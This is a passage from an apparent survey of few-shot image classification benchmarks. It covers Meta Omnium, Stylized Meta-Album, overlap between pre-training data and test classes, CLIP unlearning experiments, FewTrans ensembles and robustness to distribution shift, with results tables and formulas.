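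The table gives results for models trained on one type of task at a time. Segmentation scores measure the overlap between predicted and true areas. Meta-Curvature is a version of MAML that also learns how to scale its adaptation steps.

| Method | Classification, seen datasets | Classification, unseen | Segmentation, seen datasets | Segmentation, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 70.4% | 59.4% | 75.8% | 57.2% |
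| Meta-Curvature | 64.8% | 61.4% | 65.6% | 49.8% |
| MAML | 58.7% | 61.6% | 54.7% | 42.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 42.3% | 48.2% | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Training from scratch | 31.5% | 42.0% | 42.8% | 37.6% |

MAML classifies more accurately on unseen datasets than on seen ones because the unseen datasets are easier. A network trained from scratch on each support set also scores 10.5 points higher on them. Prototypical networks beat this network by 38.9 points on seen datasets and 17.4 on unseen ones, while MAML beats it by 27.2 and 19.6. The benefit of training on the seen datasets is therefore smaller on unseen ones for both methods, and it shrinks more for prototypical networks.

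Bohdal and colleagues call prototypical networks the most robust method because these networks have the best average rank on unseen datasets across the three types of task. In classification alone, MAML and Meta-Curvature score higher. The poor results for fine-tuning call for some caution, since it had only 20 training steps per task, compared with 100 in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

Training on all three types together usually made results worse. Prototypical networks fell from 70.4% to 65.9% on classification and from 75.8% to 63.3% on segmentation. Proto-MAML's accuracy on unseen classification datasets, however, rose from 49.7% to 63.7%. Learning to adapt to three types of task did not reliably prepare a model for a fourth, regression, on which some methods did no better than always predicting the average value.

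### Images with controlled styles

Meta-Album's hidden biases are hard to study because nobody chose or measured them. In *Stylized Meta-Album* (December 2025), Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues turned 12 Meta-Album datasets into a collection where researchers can set the strength of such a bias. They took 20 classes from each dataset and redrew the images in 20 styles, including schools of painting and natural scenes such as clouds. Each combination of class and style forms a group, giving 400 groups per dataset and 4,800 in total.

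Their technique, adaptive instance normalization, works on the features that a network computes from an image. For each feature channel, it replaces a value x with

σ_style × (x − μ_content) / σ_content + μ_style,

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation in the content image or the style image. If the content image has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the style image has 5 and 3, a value of 3 becomes 8. A second network turns the new features back into a picture. The object stays recognizable while its colours and textures change. After selecting the styles, Mussard and colleagues checked them by comparing a classifier's accuracy on redrawn and original images. On average, it retained more than 80% of its original accuracy for every selected style.

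The main experiment uses K classes and K styles and pairs each class with one style. The training set keeps all the images from these K combinations of class and style, but only a fraction μ of those from the other K(K − 1) combinations. The test set is balanced. With four classes, 100 images per full combination and μ = 0.05, each class has 100 training images in its main style and five in each of the others. A model can classify 87% of the training images correctly by style alone, but only 25% of the test images.

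Mussard and colleagues compared seven training methods by their accuracy on the worst group. Simple methods that balance the classes or groups remained competitive with more elaborate ones, as earlier studies had found with only a few groups. But adding groups changed the ranking of the methods and reduced the effect of the bias. This is partly due to the design. With μ fixed at 0.05, the main style covers 95% of a class's images when there are two styles but only 65% when there are 12, so the shortcut becomes less reliable as the number of styles grows.

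When there are many groups, chance variation in a few images can determine which one has the lowest accuracy. Mussard and colleagues therefore propose choosing a model's settings by average accuracy over the M worst groups, and report that this improved accuracy on the worst group when there were many groups. They also tested methods that use unlabelled images to adapt a model to a new style. The larger number of test scenarios made the error bars 73% smaller than on existing benchmarks when both styles had the same classes, and 28% smaller when the classes could differ.

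None of these experiments is a few-shot test, because the models are tested on the same classes they trained on. Mussard and colleagues suggest using the collection to study how few-shot methods exploit backgrounds and styles. A direct way to do this would be to use a support set with every dog in one style and every cat in another.

### What the extra breadth costs

Meta-Dataset has about 53 million images and takes up 210 gigabytes, compared with 1 gigabyte for mini-ImageNet. Its support sets of up to 500 images also strain the memory of methods that must process a whole episode at once. The fairness experiments on Stylized Meta-Album took about 5,000 hours on graphics processors. Meta Omnium shows that a broad benchmark can use less storage and computation. It takes up 3.1 gigabytes, and a complete run on one older graphics card takes from 1.8 hours for prototypical networks to 14.9 hours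 for fine-tuning.

High compute requirements can weaken the evidence as well as exclude smaller research groups. BiT has wide margins of error on VTAB+MD because it was run on a tenth as many episodes as the other methods. When training takes a lot of compute, researchers are also less likely to repeat runs or tune every method equally well.

Breadth also makes failures harder to explain. A model trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned scores 67% on traffic signs and 35% on MSCOCO, both new to the model. The two datasets differ in image type, the number and similarity of their classes, and how tightly the images are cropped, so we can't tell from the scores alone which difference matters. Researchers can narrow down the cause by testing a model trained on similar images and an untrained model on the same tasks. The comparisons on Meta-Dataset and Meta Omnium were informative largely because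 they included such controls.

No single replacement has become standard. In 2026, researchers were still using Omniglot, mini-ImageNet and BSCD-FSL, and Luo, Zhang and colleagues introduced FewTrans, another benchmark for pre-trained models. Researchers have also used the broader collections outside few-shot classification. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) used 1,069 ORBIT clips to test whether models that handle both text and video can recognize objects and answer questions about them.

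### Which shifts each benchmark includes

The table compares the benchmarks by the four kinds of shift. "Varied" means that tasks differ in size, but models can train on the same range of sizes.

| Benchmark | New classes | New kind of image | Change within a task | New mix or format of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, mini-ImageNet | Yes | No | No | No |
| TieredImageNet, FC100 | Yes, less related | No | No | No |
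| BSCD-FSL | Yes | Yes | No | More examples per class |
| Support-query shift tests | Yes | New alterations | Yes, artificial | No |
| Meta-Dataset | Yes | Yes, on unseen datasets | Class proportions only | Varied |
| VTAB+MD | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, such as counting and locating |
| ORBIT | Yes, new users' objects | Only if trained elsewhere | Yes, natural clutter | Varied |
| Meta-Album | Yes | Yes, on unseen datasets | Not controlled | Yes, 5-way to 2–20-way |
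| Meta Omnium | Yes | Yes, on unseen datasets | No | Yes, an unseen type of task |
| Stylized Meta-Album | No | Yes, new styles | Possible, but not tested | Yes, new mix of styles |

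## Can the benchmarks test models pre-trained on web data?

Mini-ImageNet keeps its novel classes separate from its base classes, but a model's pre-training data may include the novel classes. These classes, such as lion, ant and trifle, are ordinary ImageNet classes, so a backbone pre-trained on all of ImageNet has been trained on photographs of every one. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned web images, which almost certainly include lions and ants. Those images are not public, so outside researchers can't check exactly what they contain. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues objected to pre-training on the same kind of image as the test, and web data may contain the test classes as well.

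### Scores with and without pre-training

To measure the effect of pre-training, Hu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, trained prototypical networks on each benchmark's base classes, starting from either random weights or a pre-trained backbone. The backbones were a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracy for the first two benchmarks and average accuracy over ten datasets for Meta-Dataset.

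| Backbone | Pre-training | Mini-ImageNet | CIFAR-FS | Meta-Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 72.2% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, no labels | 92.0% | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, with labels | 97.4% | 87.6% | 70.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Captioned web images (CLIP) | 92.2% | 82.6% | 75.0% |
| Vision transformer | None | 49.1% | 59.8% | 52.8% |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet, no labels | 98.0% | 92.5% | 78.4% |
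| Vision transformer | ImageNet, with labels | 99.4% | 93.6% | 79.3% |

Pre-training without labels doubles the transformer's accuracy on mini-ImageNet. Most of the gain requires no training on the benchmark, since the same pre-trained features reach 97.0% with plain prototypes.

Prototypical networks, MetaOptNet and a Bayesian method called MetaQDA all score between 92.0% and 93.1% on one-shot mini-ImageNet tasks when they use the pre-trained transformer. On CIFAR-FS, which has smaller images, their scores range from 70.2% to 81.1%.

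Omniglot is harder for these models. Hu and colleagues combined pre-training, episodes and fine-tuning in a method called P>M>F. Using a larger transformer trained only on ImageNet, it scored 81.4% on Meta-Dataset's Omniglot tasks, slightly below CrossTransformers' 82.2%. Its average across all ten datasets was almost 5 points higher than that of CrossTransformers. When the models could also train on other Omniglot characters, P>M>F reached 91.8%, while the best method with a much smaller ResNet-18 reached 95.0%. Omniglot is harder still for vision-language models because its characters have numbers instead of descriptive names.

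### How much the overlap contributes

The effect of ImageNet's labels suggests that the overlap matters on mini-ImageNet. For the ResNet-50, labels add 5.4 points on mini-ImageNet and 3.6 on CIFAR-FS but lower the Meta-Dataset average by 2.2. The gain is largest on mini-ImageNet, whose test classes are among the labelled ones. Pre-training with labels also uses a different algorithm from pre-training without them, so labels may not explain the whole pattern.

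Hu and colleagues regard labelled pre-training as an unfair upper bound. They don't think the overlap in unlabelled images explains their strong results, because CLIP does about as well without training on ImageNet. But this comparison addresses only the reuse of ImageNet's photographs, and CLIP can still learn about lions from a different photograph whose caption mentions one.

*Context-Aware Meta-Learning* (Fifty, Duan and colleagues, 2023) reports higher mini-ImageNet scores for a later model, CAML, but CAML's training included all of mini-ImageNet's test classes. CAML passes the labelled support embeddings and the query embedding through a transformer, which predicts the query's class. This transformer was trained on labelled tasks from ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes, which include the test classes, as well as on fungi, everyday objects and paintings. The rule for evaluating CAML still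 seems stricter than the earlier one, because the model could not train on a benchmark's own training set or change its weights at test time.

The table gives one-shot accuracy. The first three methods use CLIP's image encoder. P>M>F uses a different pre-trained backbone and also trains on each benchmark's base classes.

| Method | Mini-ImageNet | CIFAR-FS | Birds | Aircraft | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
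| Prototypes, CLIP unchanged | 85.3% | 57.7% | 87.0% | 62.4% | 22.7% |
| Prototypes, CLIP trained further | 92.1% | 62.9% | 59.4% | 37.9% | 22.4% |
| CAML | 96.2% | 70.8% | 91.8% | 63.3% | 21.5% |
| P>M>F | 95.3% | 84.3% | 92.3% | 79.8% | 27.0% |

The first two rows show that a gain on mini-ImageNet can be misleading. Training CLIP further on ImageNet and the other three collections raised its accuracy on mini-ImageNet by almost 7 points, but lowered it by more than 24 on aircraft and birds. Fifty and colleagues attribute these losses to overfitting that distorted CLIP's embeddings. CAML avoids this problem by leaving the encoder unchanged, but it does little better than guessing on X-rays.

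Individual test images can also overlap with the training data. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) finds that near-identical images in the training data raise measured accuracy on ImageNet. Different training collections may contain different numbers of these images, which makes comparisons between the models unfair.

Newer benchmarks have the same problem. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) compares the class names of Meta-Album and ImageNet by matching words and by measuring the similarity of their CLIP embeddings. It finds significant similarities even for Meta-Album's satellite image and human action classes.

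### Does the overlap matter?

Hu and colleagues concede that class overlap violates meta-learning's definition of few-shot learning. They argue that large-scale pre-training makes overlap almost unavoidable, and that a benchmark can still measure how quickly a model builds a classifier from a few labels. They recommend letting researchers choose any pre-training data and architecture, as long as they report both clearly. A new few-shot method would then have to improve on simple baselines that use the same backbone.

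This is a sensible test for someone who wants to sort common objects, because a model can be useful even if its pre-training data included lions. It's less suitable for classes that might resemble nothing in the pre-training data. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri, 2025) gives two examples, emerging diseases and new types of harmful AI-generated content.

Even for familiar classes, a high score doesn't show that the model learned from the support set. In *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification*, Ferragu, Chagniot and Coyette (2024) tested CLIP without further training. One method compares each query with the embeddings of the class names and ignores the support images, so it makes the same predictions with one example per class as with five. Another combines these predictions with ordinary prototype predictions. The paper reports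 that the combined method outperformed the leading few-shot methods on widely used benchmarks.

Researchers can separate what a model already knew from what it learns from the examples by also reporting zero-shot accuracy, the score from class names alone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning via Multi-View Collaborative Optimization with Vision-Language Models* that many standard test sets for CLIP contain images much like its training data. They propose seven sets that differ more from that data, including images of skin diseases, steel defects and galaxies. With a ResNet-50, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is 58.2% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes but only 13.9% on ten types of galaxy. Their method, with 16 examples per class, raises these scores to 66.3% and 56.8%. Accuracy on the galaxy test therefore depends much more on the examples, although the ImageNet score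 is higher.

### Making a model forget

Kravets and colleagues tried to restore the original condition that the test classes be new to the model. Retraining CLIP without them would cost too much and require its unreleased data, so they removed what the existing model had learned about those classes.

1. Measure how important each weight is for the classes to forget (F_f) and for other images (F_r), using the size of the loss gradients.
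2. Select the weights for which F_f is more than α times F_r.
3. Multiply each selected weight by the smaller of λF_r / F_f and 1. With λ = 1, a weight that matters ten times as much for the forgotten classes shrinks to a tenth of its size.
4. Run the few-shot methods on the altered model.

Zero-shot accuracy on the forgotten classes fell almost to zero, while accuracy on separate validation datasets changed little. The researchers then tested 13 few-shot methods, whose accuracy fell by 55% on average. CoOp, which learns the words of the text prompt from examples, fell from 71.4% to 15.3% across seven datasets and reached only 22.0% even with 16 examples per class. The researchers' own method, which makes larger changes to the model, reached 76.9%.

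So most of the tested methods seem better at using CLIP's existing knowledge than at adding to it. Alternatively, the forgetting procedure may also have damaged the model's ability to learn. To check this, Kravets and colleagues trained smaller-scale CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet, with and without certain classes, and report similar trends. This supports their interpretation, but a model trained only on ImageNet may not learn the way one trained on 400 million images does.

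### Settings that a few examples can't determine

Researchers comparing how well pre-trained models adapt must also decide how to choose settings such as the learning rate without a large validation set, since a real user wouldn't have one. Luo, Zhang and colleagues designed their 2026 benchmark, FewTrans, around this problem.

Across ten one-shot tasks from the same satellite dataset, the best number of training rounds ranged from 15 to 40, and the best learning rate for the backbone varied 25-fold. Changing the settings could move accuracy on a single task from around 20% to more than 60%. The settings that worked best on average also differed between datasets, so tuning on one dataset doesn't reliably provide good values for another.

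Cross-validation on the support set doesn't solve this. It is impossible with one example per class. With more examples, the best settings for the reduced training set may differ from the best settings for the full set. In tests, settings chosen this way gave lower accuracy than the settings that worked best on average across the dataset, especially when there were few examples.

FewTrans avoids choosing. It finds reasonable settings on a separate dataset, then builds a grid of higher and lower values around them. For an image-only model, three values each for the backbone's learning rate, the classifier's learning rate and the number of training rounds give 27 versions. The protocol adapts the model once with each combination and averages the resulting class scores,

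S(x) = (1/N) Σ g_i(x),

where g_i(x) contains the scores that version i gives to image x, and N is the number of versions. The class with the highest average wins.

Nine versions with different combinations of learning rates scored between 42.5% and 71.0% on satellite images, averaging 60.0%. Their ensemble scored 70.2%, close to the best version, without anyone having to identify that version. On aircraft images, the ensemble scored 63.4%, higher than any single version. The protocol therefore also measures how much a method gains from combining several models, and a user who trains only one won't get that gain.

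Luo, Zhang and colleagues argue that the protocol penalizes methods that are sensitive to their settings, because bad versions lower the average. The correlation between sensitivity and this penalty was 0.38, so sensitivity accounts for only about 14% of the variation.

### What FewTrans finds

FewTrans uses ten datasets, including sketches, satellite images, fungi, plant diseases and aircraft. Its designers chose them from more than 40 candidates, requiring class names in ordinary language and excluding datasets that were too easy, had many wrong labels or duplicated another domain. They did not exclude classes that a model might have seen in pre-training. Most tasks have 2 to 15 classes, with up to ten examples of each, and the standard test runs 600 tasks per dataset.

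The table compares pre-trained models after fine-tuning all their weights. DINOv2 learns from images without labels.

| Pre-trained model | Pre-training images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | About 1 million | 68.9% |
| Five newer networks | About 1 million | 77.4–78.0% |
| BiT | 14 million | 79.5% |
| CLIP | 400 million | 82.7% |
| DINOv2, small | 142 million | 82.8% |
| DINOv2, base | 142 million | 85.3% |

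Models trained on more images generally score higher, but DINOv2 beats CLIP with about a third as many images. The comparison also can't show whether a model scores higher because it has better features or because it saw the test classes during pre-training. Dumoulin and colleagues found that such exposure raised BiT's accuracy on aircraft and birds.

The choice of adaptation method matters less. With CLIP's image encoder, fitting only a linear classifier gives 77.2%. Full fine-tuning gives 81.0%, slightly below each of seven methods that train a small number of weights, which score between 81.2% and 82.3%. The paper's analysis nonetheless starts from the claim that full fine-tuning consistently beats such methods.

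The result is different when the methods can also use CLIP's text encoder. Fine-tuning the text encoder alone does best, at 83.8%, followed by fine-tuning both encoders at 82.7%. Six methods designed for vision-language models reach 80.1% to 81.5%, and zero-shot accuracy is 69.1%.

A second test adapts CLIP to some classes of a dataset, then measures how accurately it recognizes other classes by name, without examples. All six specialized methods score between 64.4% and 68.7%, below the 69.3% of unadapted CLIP. Fine-tuning both encoders gives 71.3%. A method can therefore make a model better at the classes in its support set but worse at related ones.

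CLIP's weaknesses reflect the text it was trained on. It trails the small DINOv2 by 15 points on fungi, whose names are mostly scientific Latin, and by almost 13 on plant diseases. Ignoring the class names and fine-tuning only the image encoder raises CLIP's accuracy from 54.8% to 58.9% on fungi and from 77.2% to 83.7% on plant diseases.

### The same classes in different images

FewTrans leaves tests in which the support and test images differ to future work. Other researchers use a design that reverses mini-ImageNet's, with familiar classes and a new kind of image. A model adapts to a few ordinary ImageNet photographs of each class, then has to recognize the same classes in one of several variants:

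- ImageNet-V2 contains photographs newly collected to resemble the original test set.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains about 50,000 sketches.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs from 200 classes that a standard ResNet-50 misclassified.
- ObjectNet shows 113 of the classes with unusual rotations, backgrounds and viewpoints.

This design measures whether what a model learns from the examples applies to other images. It doesn't require proof that the classes were absent from pre-training.

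*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) used all five variants with 1, 5 or about 13 training images per class. It also tested models on animal photographs from new camera locations and tissue scans from new hospitals. Each training set contains about 1,000 to 30,000 images in total, so these are not few-shot tasks in the usual sense.

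The table averages accuracy over the three training-set sizes. All the networks are vision transformers of the same size. MSN and DINO learned from ImageNet without labels. Except in the zero-shot row, the researchers froze the network and fitted a new classifier.

| Model | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, variants | Animals, ordinary | Animals, new cameras | Tissue, ordinary | Tissue, new hospitals |
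|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 67.9% | 57.4% | 9.7% | 16.8% | 50.5% | 51.6% |
| CLIP | 50.8% | 27.5% | 23.8% | 19.1% | 84.9% | 77.3% |
| MSN | 61.4% | 22.8% | 24.8% | 19.7% | 86.4% | 78.8% |
| DINO | 56.7% | 22.0% | 27.4% | 19.8% | 86.9% | 84.3% |

No model is consistently the most robust. CLIP leads on the ImageNet variants, and DINO leads on the other two shifts, though only by a tiny margin on animals. MSN beats CLIP by more than 10 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs but trails it on the variants.

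CLIP's zero-shot score on the ImageNet variants is more than twice its score with a classifier fitted to the examples. Its robustness there comes largely from knowledge that the new classifier discards. On the tissue scans, which have two classes, CLIP's zero-shot score is close to chance, so it needs the examples.

Singh and colleagues also tested methods intended to improve robustness. They required a method to pass two tests:

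ρ = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy) > 0

τ = shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy of the reference model > 0

The curve β, fitted to standard models, predicts a model's accuracy under distribution shift from its ordinary accuracy. A model can do well on the first test and still perform poorly. On the animal photographs, zero-shot CLIP is 8.5 points above the curve, but 23.2 points less accurate on the new cameras than a reference model trained on the full dataset.

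Most methods improved robustness on ImageNet but not consistently on the other datasets. The exception was WiSE-FT with CLIP, which passed both tests on all three datasets at every training-set size. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. On tissue scans, however, the researchers changed its mixing setting from one half to 1, so that result is weaker evidence for averaging the two models equally.

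Few-shot tasks can also mix kinds of image within a class. Fifty and colleagues combined photographs and paintings, so a model might have to recognize a photographed tower from a single painted one. CAML scored 63.8% on these one-shot tasks, compared with 82.6% on photographs alone and 51.1% on paintings alone. The mixed score is only 3 points below the average of the other two, so much of the difficulty may come from the paintings themselves.

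### Deciding when to stop adapting

Choosing settings is even harder when the test images will differ from the examples. In *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, Wang, Liu and Kong (2025) choose them using about 50 validation images per ImageNet class, which they retrieve from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images.

These images can't simply replace a normal validation set. As CLIP adapts to the examples, its accuracy on them rises while its accuracy on the retrieved images falls. Selecting by the first measure always favours the last snapshot, and selecting by the second favours the original model. The researchers therefore compute

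score = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is the snapshot's accuracy on the examples minus the lowest value during training, and b is the same difference for the retrieved images. Suppose the two accuracies are 70% and 80% at the start, 90% and 76% halfway, and 100% and 60% at the end. The pairs (a, b) are (0, 20), (20, 16) and (30, 0), so the scores are 0, 17.8 and 0, and the rule picks the middle snapshot. In a case like this, it can never pick the original model, even if all adaptation is harmful.

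The table compares methods that adapt CLIP to 4 or 16 photographs per class. The variants column averages results on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. SWAT and VEST (the researchers' own method) also train on about 500 retrieved images per class.

| Method | Ordinary, 4 examples | Variants, 4 | Ordinary, 16 | Variants, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, simple prompts | 66.75% | 57.15% | 66.75% | 57.15% |
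| Zero-shot, detailed prompts | 69.64% | 60.04% | 69.64% | 60.04% |
| CoOp | 70.29% | 59.74% | 71.69% | 59.24% |
| Fine-tuned image encoder | 70.35% | 59.21% | 72.32% | 59.33% |
| SWAT | 72.03% | 63.02% | 73.48% | 63.35% |
| VEST | 73.26% | 63.46% | 75.39% | 64.24% |

More examples don't necessarily make a model more robust. Going from 4 to 16 examples raises CoOp's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 1.4 points but lowers its accuracy on the variants by half a point. Unadapted CLIP with detailed prompts is more accurate on the variants than both CoOp and the fine-tuned encoder.

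With 16 examples, using the new score to decide when to stop training raises the fine-tuned encoder's accuracy on the variants from 59.33% to 60.94%. Adding the retrieved images to its training raises this to 63.28%, but raises accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 0.3 points. The retrieved images differ from ImageNet's photographs, so part of the gain on the variants may come from training on more varied images rather than from learning more from the few examples.

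The ranking of backbones can also reverse between ordinary photographs and the variants. With standard fine-tuning on 16 examples, DINOv2 beats CLIP by 4.7 points on the photographs but trails it by 3.8 on the variants. With VEST, DINOv2 leads on both.

Even sketches and renditions may not be new to web-trained models. Wang, Liu and Kong state that CLIP's training data do not overlap with the ImageNet test sets. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) disputes the earlier analysis of this overlap. It finds similar images in YFCC100M, a public collection that supplied some of CLIP's training data, and concludes that they improve CLIP's results on natural shifts. CLIP was not as robust on the other kinds of test in that study.
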